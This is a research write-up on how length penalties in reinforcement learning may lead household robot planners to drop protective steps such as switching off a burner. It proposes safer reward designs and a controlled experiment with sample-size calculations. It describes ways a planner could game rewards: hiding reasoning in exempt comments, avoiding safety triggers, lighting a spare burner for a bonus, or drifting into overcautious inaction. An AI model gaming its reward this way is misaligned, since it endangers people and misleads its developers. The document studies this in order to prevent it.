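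The causes can also reinforce each other. If the model that writes the example plans sometimes overlooks the burner, keeping the shortest passing plans can make the omission more common, as in the shortest-of-eight calculation. A planner trained on those plans could then leave burners on more often than the model it learned from, even if length pressure caused none of that model's omissions.

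## Length rules that spare protective steps, and an experiment to test the cause

A developer can keep a planner's responses short without penalizing the command that turns off the burner. The calculations suggest four changes to the length term: penalizing only the length of the reasoning, taking the reference length from plans that include the protective steps, setting a tolerance band wide enough for those steps, and adding safety conditions to the correctness gate. No known study has tried these changes on a household planner for this purpose, so the evidence comes from calculation and from other tasks. Only the safety conditions reward turning off the burner. The other three changes remove the penalty for it, so by the earlier formula, a planner that included the step in 80% of its plans would stay at about 80%.

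### Charging only for reasoning

SymPlan's planner puts its reasoning inside tags, and its reward checks that format, so the training software could apply a length penalty only to tokens before the closing tag. SAFE-QAQ, the fraud detector, penalizes reasoning length this way. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides the output more finely and sets the penalty for each chunk of reasoning by its function. These methods suggest that a developer can penalize the length of one part of an output and not another, but neither deals with commands to a robot.

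The drawback is a longer action list, because the pointless action with the lid also goes unpenalized. The checker could help, because it is fast enough for the training software to delete one action, rerun the plan and compare the results. If nothing changes, the action is filler, and the developer can penalize only that action. This works only if the checker also tests whether the burner is off. If it tests only the goal, deleting "turn off the burner" changes nothing, so the penalty would fall on the step it was meant to spare.

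A planner could also get around the rule by moving its reasoning into the exempt text. Shi and colleagues' planner, for example, writes its plan as executable code, so it could reason in the comments. Exempting only the commands in the action library would prevent this, but it would not protect the reasoning that leads to those commands, which some of the weaker models in IS-Bench seemed to depend on.

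### A safer reference length and a wider band

SymPlan compares the length of each response with that of the shortest one that has passed, even if that one left the burner on. A developer could instead use a plan known to be safe as the reference. Lu and colleagues have such plans for IS-Bench. GPT-4o drafted one for each task, and annotators ran it in the simulator to confirm that it worked and dealt with every listed hazard. Checking plans this way takes human labor. The plans also contain only a list of 2 to 15 actions, so a developer could compare them only with the planner's action list, not its whole response.

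The reference length should be an upper limit rather than a target. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* warns that a model rewarded for approaching an exact token count can fill the budget with repetition. But an upper limit alone gives full reward to any shorter plan, including one that omits turning off the burner.

The tolerance band must be wide enough for all of a plan's protective steps plus any length the reasoning adds. The pasta plan's two protective steps would fit easily within 200 tokens, but a response that had already used 190 of them on reasoning would exceed the band by adding the step that closes the tap. A separate band of perhaps six commands for the action list would prevent this.

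Giving more tasks the 400-token band appears to add little length. Shi and colleagues gave it to tasks whose pass rate fell below a threshold. When they raised that threshold from 25% to 75%, the average response on the larger task set grew from 205 to 217 tokens, and strict passes went from 97.1% to 97.6%, a difference of about one test episode. They did not count protective steps. Responses can also fill spare room in the band with filler, since length within the band doesn't affect the reward.

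### Adding safety conditions to the gate

SymPlan's checker could test IS-Bench's triggered conditions with modest changes. A pre-caution, such as moving the oil bottle before lighting the burner, can become a precondition of the risky action, and the checker already records failed preconditions. A post-caution needs a new test at the end of the plan, such as checking that the stove is off again if the plan turned it on.

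If a developer leaves out the trigger and just adds "the stove is off" and "the tap is off" to the pasta task's goal condition, doing nothing scores higher than cooking the pasta and leaving both devices on. Both predicates are true before the robot moves, so an empty plan meets two of the three predicates and scores −0.5 + 2.5 × 2/3 = 1.17 under SymPlan's formula. A plan that cooks the pasta but leaves both devices on meets one predicate and scores 0.33.

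Treating an unmet safety condition like a failed precondition avoids this. The careless plan earns 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, the empty plan stays at −0.5, and the safe plan earns 2.5. The one-point deduction is fifty times the 0.02 penalty in the earlier example. The careless plan also fails the gate, so it can't get the length reward of up to 0.5. But the formula subtracts only one point however many errors a plan contains, so if a plan leaves the burner on, closing the tap earns nothing. Subtracting a point for each unmet condition would fix that.

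Most of the work is in writing the conditions. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o propose safety principles, narrowed them to 30 by hand, and had the model translate those into predicates and triggers. But a condition triggered by "turn on the stove" covers every task with a stove, so the work grows with the number of device types rather than the number of training tasks, which is 2,117 in SymPlan.

SafetyALFRED is another source, because Torres-Fonseca and colleagues define each hazard by a scene condition and an action that removes it. They instruct the planner to remove every hazard before continuing with the task. A planner that followed this rule literally when cooking the pasta would switch off the burner before the water boiled, so these hazards would need triggers as well.

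A planner could satisfy the new checker in unwanted ways. It could avoid the trigger, for example by using SymPlan's "heat" command, which makes food hot without turning anything on. It could switch off every device in the room, which is safe but adds unnecessary steps. If the developer gave a bonus for each condition met, the planner could light a spare burner and turn it off again to earn an extra bonus. A pass-or-fail gate avoids this last problem because it gives no bonus for meeting extra conditions.

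Safety conditions would also change the supervised examples. Shi and colleagues drop a task when none of the larger model's samples passes. If only 10% of that model's plans turned off the burner, eight samples would include no safe plan 43% of the time, and the task would be dropped. The planner would then train on fewer of the tasks it most needs to learn from.

*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) is a precedent for this kind of checker. It trains a model for robot task planning with rewards from a program that validates plans, and it ranks safety violations as worse than failed preconditions, and failed preconditions as worse than missed goals. This favors a safe plan that fails over an unsafe one that succeeds, which protects people but also encourages inaction.

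### Four tests of a good penalty

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, examined how to teach an agent rules that don't affect whether it finishes its task, such as not calling customers outside business hours. (Noah Shi is not one of SymPlan's developers.) They keep the reward for the outcome and add a second signal from a program that checks each action. The program penalizes actions that break a rule and credits actions that fulfill a pending obligation. The training software normalizes this signal and the outcome reward separately, so that neither overwhelms the other.

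A penalty for leaving a burner on helps when every pasta plan in a group passes a checker that tests only whether the goal was met. Without the penalty, a length term may be the only thing separating the plans' scores, and it favors shorter plans, including those that skip turning off the burner. The penalty counters this by lowering the scores of plans that leave it on.

Li and Shi propose four tests for such a penalty, which apply to the burner as follows.

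1. **Is there a specific action to penalize, which a program can check?** Li and Shi advise against penalizing omissions, because an agent penalized for unproductive steps can avoid the penalty by taking no steps at all. Leaving a burner on is an omission. But one of their own rules penalizes submitting a code change without testing it, which turns a missing test into a wrong action. The equivalent here is to penalize ending the plan while a burner that the plan lit is still on.
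2. **Does the outcome reward still drive the task?** Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems with only a penalty for failed proof steps. Its success fell to about zero in all three runs.
3. **Does the compliant action earn a matching credit?** Turning off a lit burner should earn one, payable once per burner. When Li and Shi removed the credit, agents learned the rules more slowly and less reliably.
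4. **Does the agent already try the compliant action, and is the rule hard to game?** A credit can't reinforce an action that the model never takes. In one task, the agent had to request access before writing to a file, and every method that relied on rewards alone scored zero. One demonstration was enough to bring success to 100%.

SymPlan's smaller action set fails the fourth test because it has no command to switch a device off. With the larger set, whether it passes depends on the supervised examples. If the planner turns off the burner in 17% of its plans, as in the earlier worst case, there is a 77% chance that at least one of eight plans includes the step. At 1%, the chance falls to 8%, and the developer would need to add demonstrations.

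For their main result, Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out with shell commands. In five runs they penalized commands that delete whole directories or databases, and in five others they used only the outcome reward.

| Measure | With the penalty | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Task success | 9.7% | 12.2% |
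| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by more than 80% without the agent doing less, and the difference in task success is within the variation between runs. But both success rates are so low that the experiment can't show whether a capable agent would keep its performance. The result also applies only partly to the burner case, because deleting a database is a wrong action and the burner case involves a missing one.

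Li and Shi's simulated administration and customer-service tasks are a closer match, because their rules include checking a precondition before acting. Agents trained only on the outcome broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, close to 100% of episodes had no violations, and task success stayed high. An independent replication would be valuable, because the paper gives the number of runs behind this result as three in one place and five in another, and a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction.

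When Li and Shi kept the extra signal on after the agent had learned the rules, the agent drifted toward overly cautious, bloated episodes, so they recommend phasing the signal out. The rule also has to be a fixed test, such as "the stove is off." When they replaced the fixed test with the model's own judgment of whether it had complied, a false-alarm rate of about 6% was enough to stop the agent from learning.

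### An experiment to isolate length pressure

These changes are worth making only if length pressure removes protective steps. A direct test would train eight copies of one planner, one for each combination of four length penalties (none, reasoning only, whole output, number of actions) and two checkers (goal only, goal plus protective conditions). If length pressure is the cause, the share of triggered protective steps that the planner takes should change as follows.

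| Penalty | Goal-only checker | Goal plus protective conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays near its starting level | Stays or rises |
| Reasoning only | Falls little, if at all | Stays or rises |
| Whole output | Falls | Stays or rises |
| Number of actions | Falls | Stays or rises |

The arms must differ only in these two respects. They should share a starting planner whose examples were chosen at random from the passing plans, since choosing the shortest would build length pressure into every arm. The action set needs a command to switch devices off and should not include "heat". A correctness gate should apply to every penalty, and the penalties should be equally strong. If the whole-output penalty deducts 0.02 points for an extra action, as in the earlier example, the penalty on the number of actions should also deduct 0.02 points per action.

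SymPlan's filter, which discards groups of plans with equal rewards, should be off in every arm. Otherwise it would remove most groups in which every plan passes from the arms without a length term, but keep them in the arms with a length penalty. The arms would then train on different tasks.

The researchers would score plans that the trained planners write themselves, on tasks held out from training, and apply the full set of conditions to every arm. They would need three measures:

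- **Protective steps.** This is the number of triggered post-cautions that the plan satisfies, divided by the number triggered. The number triggered needs reporting too, because a planner can raise its share by avoiding the stove.
- **Filler.** The deletion test gives this count. Picking up a lid and putting it back takes two actions, so the software should also try deleting pairs, of which a 16-action plan has 120.
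- **Goal success.** A uniform charge per action may hurt this. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a fixed penalty on every reasoning step severely lowered a small model's scores on hard math problems.

### How many plans and training runs

Suppose the planner trained without a penalty takes 80% of triggered protective steps and the researchers want to detect a fall to 70%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, with 80% power (the chance of detecting a real fall of that size) and a 5% significance level, is

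n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p̄ is their average. With 0.80 and 0.70, the result is about 293 cases per arm. Smaller effects need many more.

| Share without the penalty | Share with the penalty | Independent cases per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 81 |
| 80% | 70% | 293 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,094 |
| 95% | 90% | 434 |

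The requirement of 293 cases assumes that they are independent, but cases from the same scene are not. IS-Bench has about 294 post-cautions, but they come from only 161 scenes, and a planner triggers only some of them. If outcomes in the same scene had a correlation of 0.3, the requirement would rise to about 366. Using the same scenes in every arm would recover some precision, because a difficult scene would then affect all arms alike. IS-Bench also draws on BEHAVIOR activities, so the researchers would have to remove any that the planner had trained on.

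Training runs are a bigger constraint. Two runs with identical settings can end with different habits, and every plan from one run shares that run's habits. With *m* cases per run and a correlation of ρ between cases from the same run, the number of runs per arm is

runs = n · (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

A ρ of 0.02 means that runs in the same arm typically differ from their average by about six percentage points. Each arm then needs nine runs with 100 cases per run, seven with 300, and at least six however many cases are used. Shi and colleagues averaged their results over three rounds of sampling from each trained planner, which does not measure how much separate training runs vary.

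The variation could be larger. If runs typically differed from their arm's average by 12 points, each arm would need more than 20 runs. Lamparth and colleagues trained four runs for each strength of length penalty, which would be too few here even with the smaller variation.

At nine runs per arm, the full design takes 72 training runs. Researchers with a smaller budget could begin with the goal-only checker and compare no penalty with the whole-output penalty, which takes 18 runs. They should name this as the main comparison in advance, because with eight arms, some comparisons would look significant by chance.

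### Reading the results

The claim would gain strong support if, under the goal-only checker, the whole-output and action-count penalties lowered the share of protective steps by at least ten percentage points while goal success held steady. Filler should also fall, since the formula treats it the same way. Adding the protective conditions to the checker should restore the protective steps. If it did not, either the conditions were too weak or the planner had stopped trying those steps.

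Other results would point to different causes. If protective steps became less common in every arm, including the one without a penalty, the cause would be training on a checker that tests only the goal, regardless of length. If penalizing only the reasoning reduced protective steps as much as penalizing the whole output, the planner would probably be losing the reasoning that leads to those steps, and exempting the action list would not help. If only the penalty on the number of actions reduced them, the concern would apply to rules that count steps and not to ordinary token penalties.

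The results would count against the claim if the penalties shortened the plans and removed filler but left the protective steps alone. The 95% interval for the change would have to exclude a ten-point fall; a nonsignificant result would not be enough. With 293 independent cases per arm and no real difference, the interval would extend about 6.5 points on either side of the estimate, so it would usually meet that standard. If the action lists did not get shorter, the experiment would need a stronger penalty before it could support either conclusion.

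Because both checkers are programs, this design tests length pressure in reinforcement learning but not preference training as a whole. To cover preference training, researchers could add a reward model trained on people's comparisons of plans as a third source of reward, and test the four penalties with it too. If people consistently preferred plans that turned off the burner, the protective steps might remain in the plans under a length penalty without any condition in the checker.
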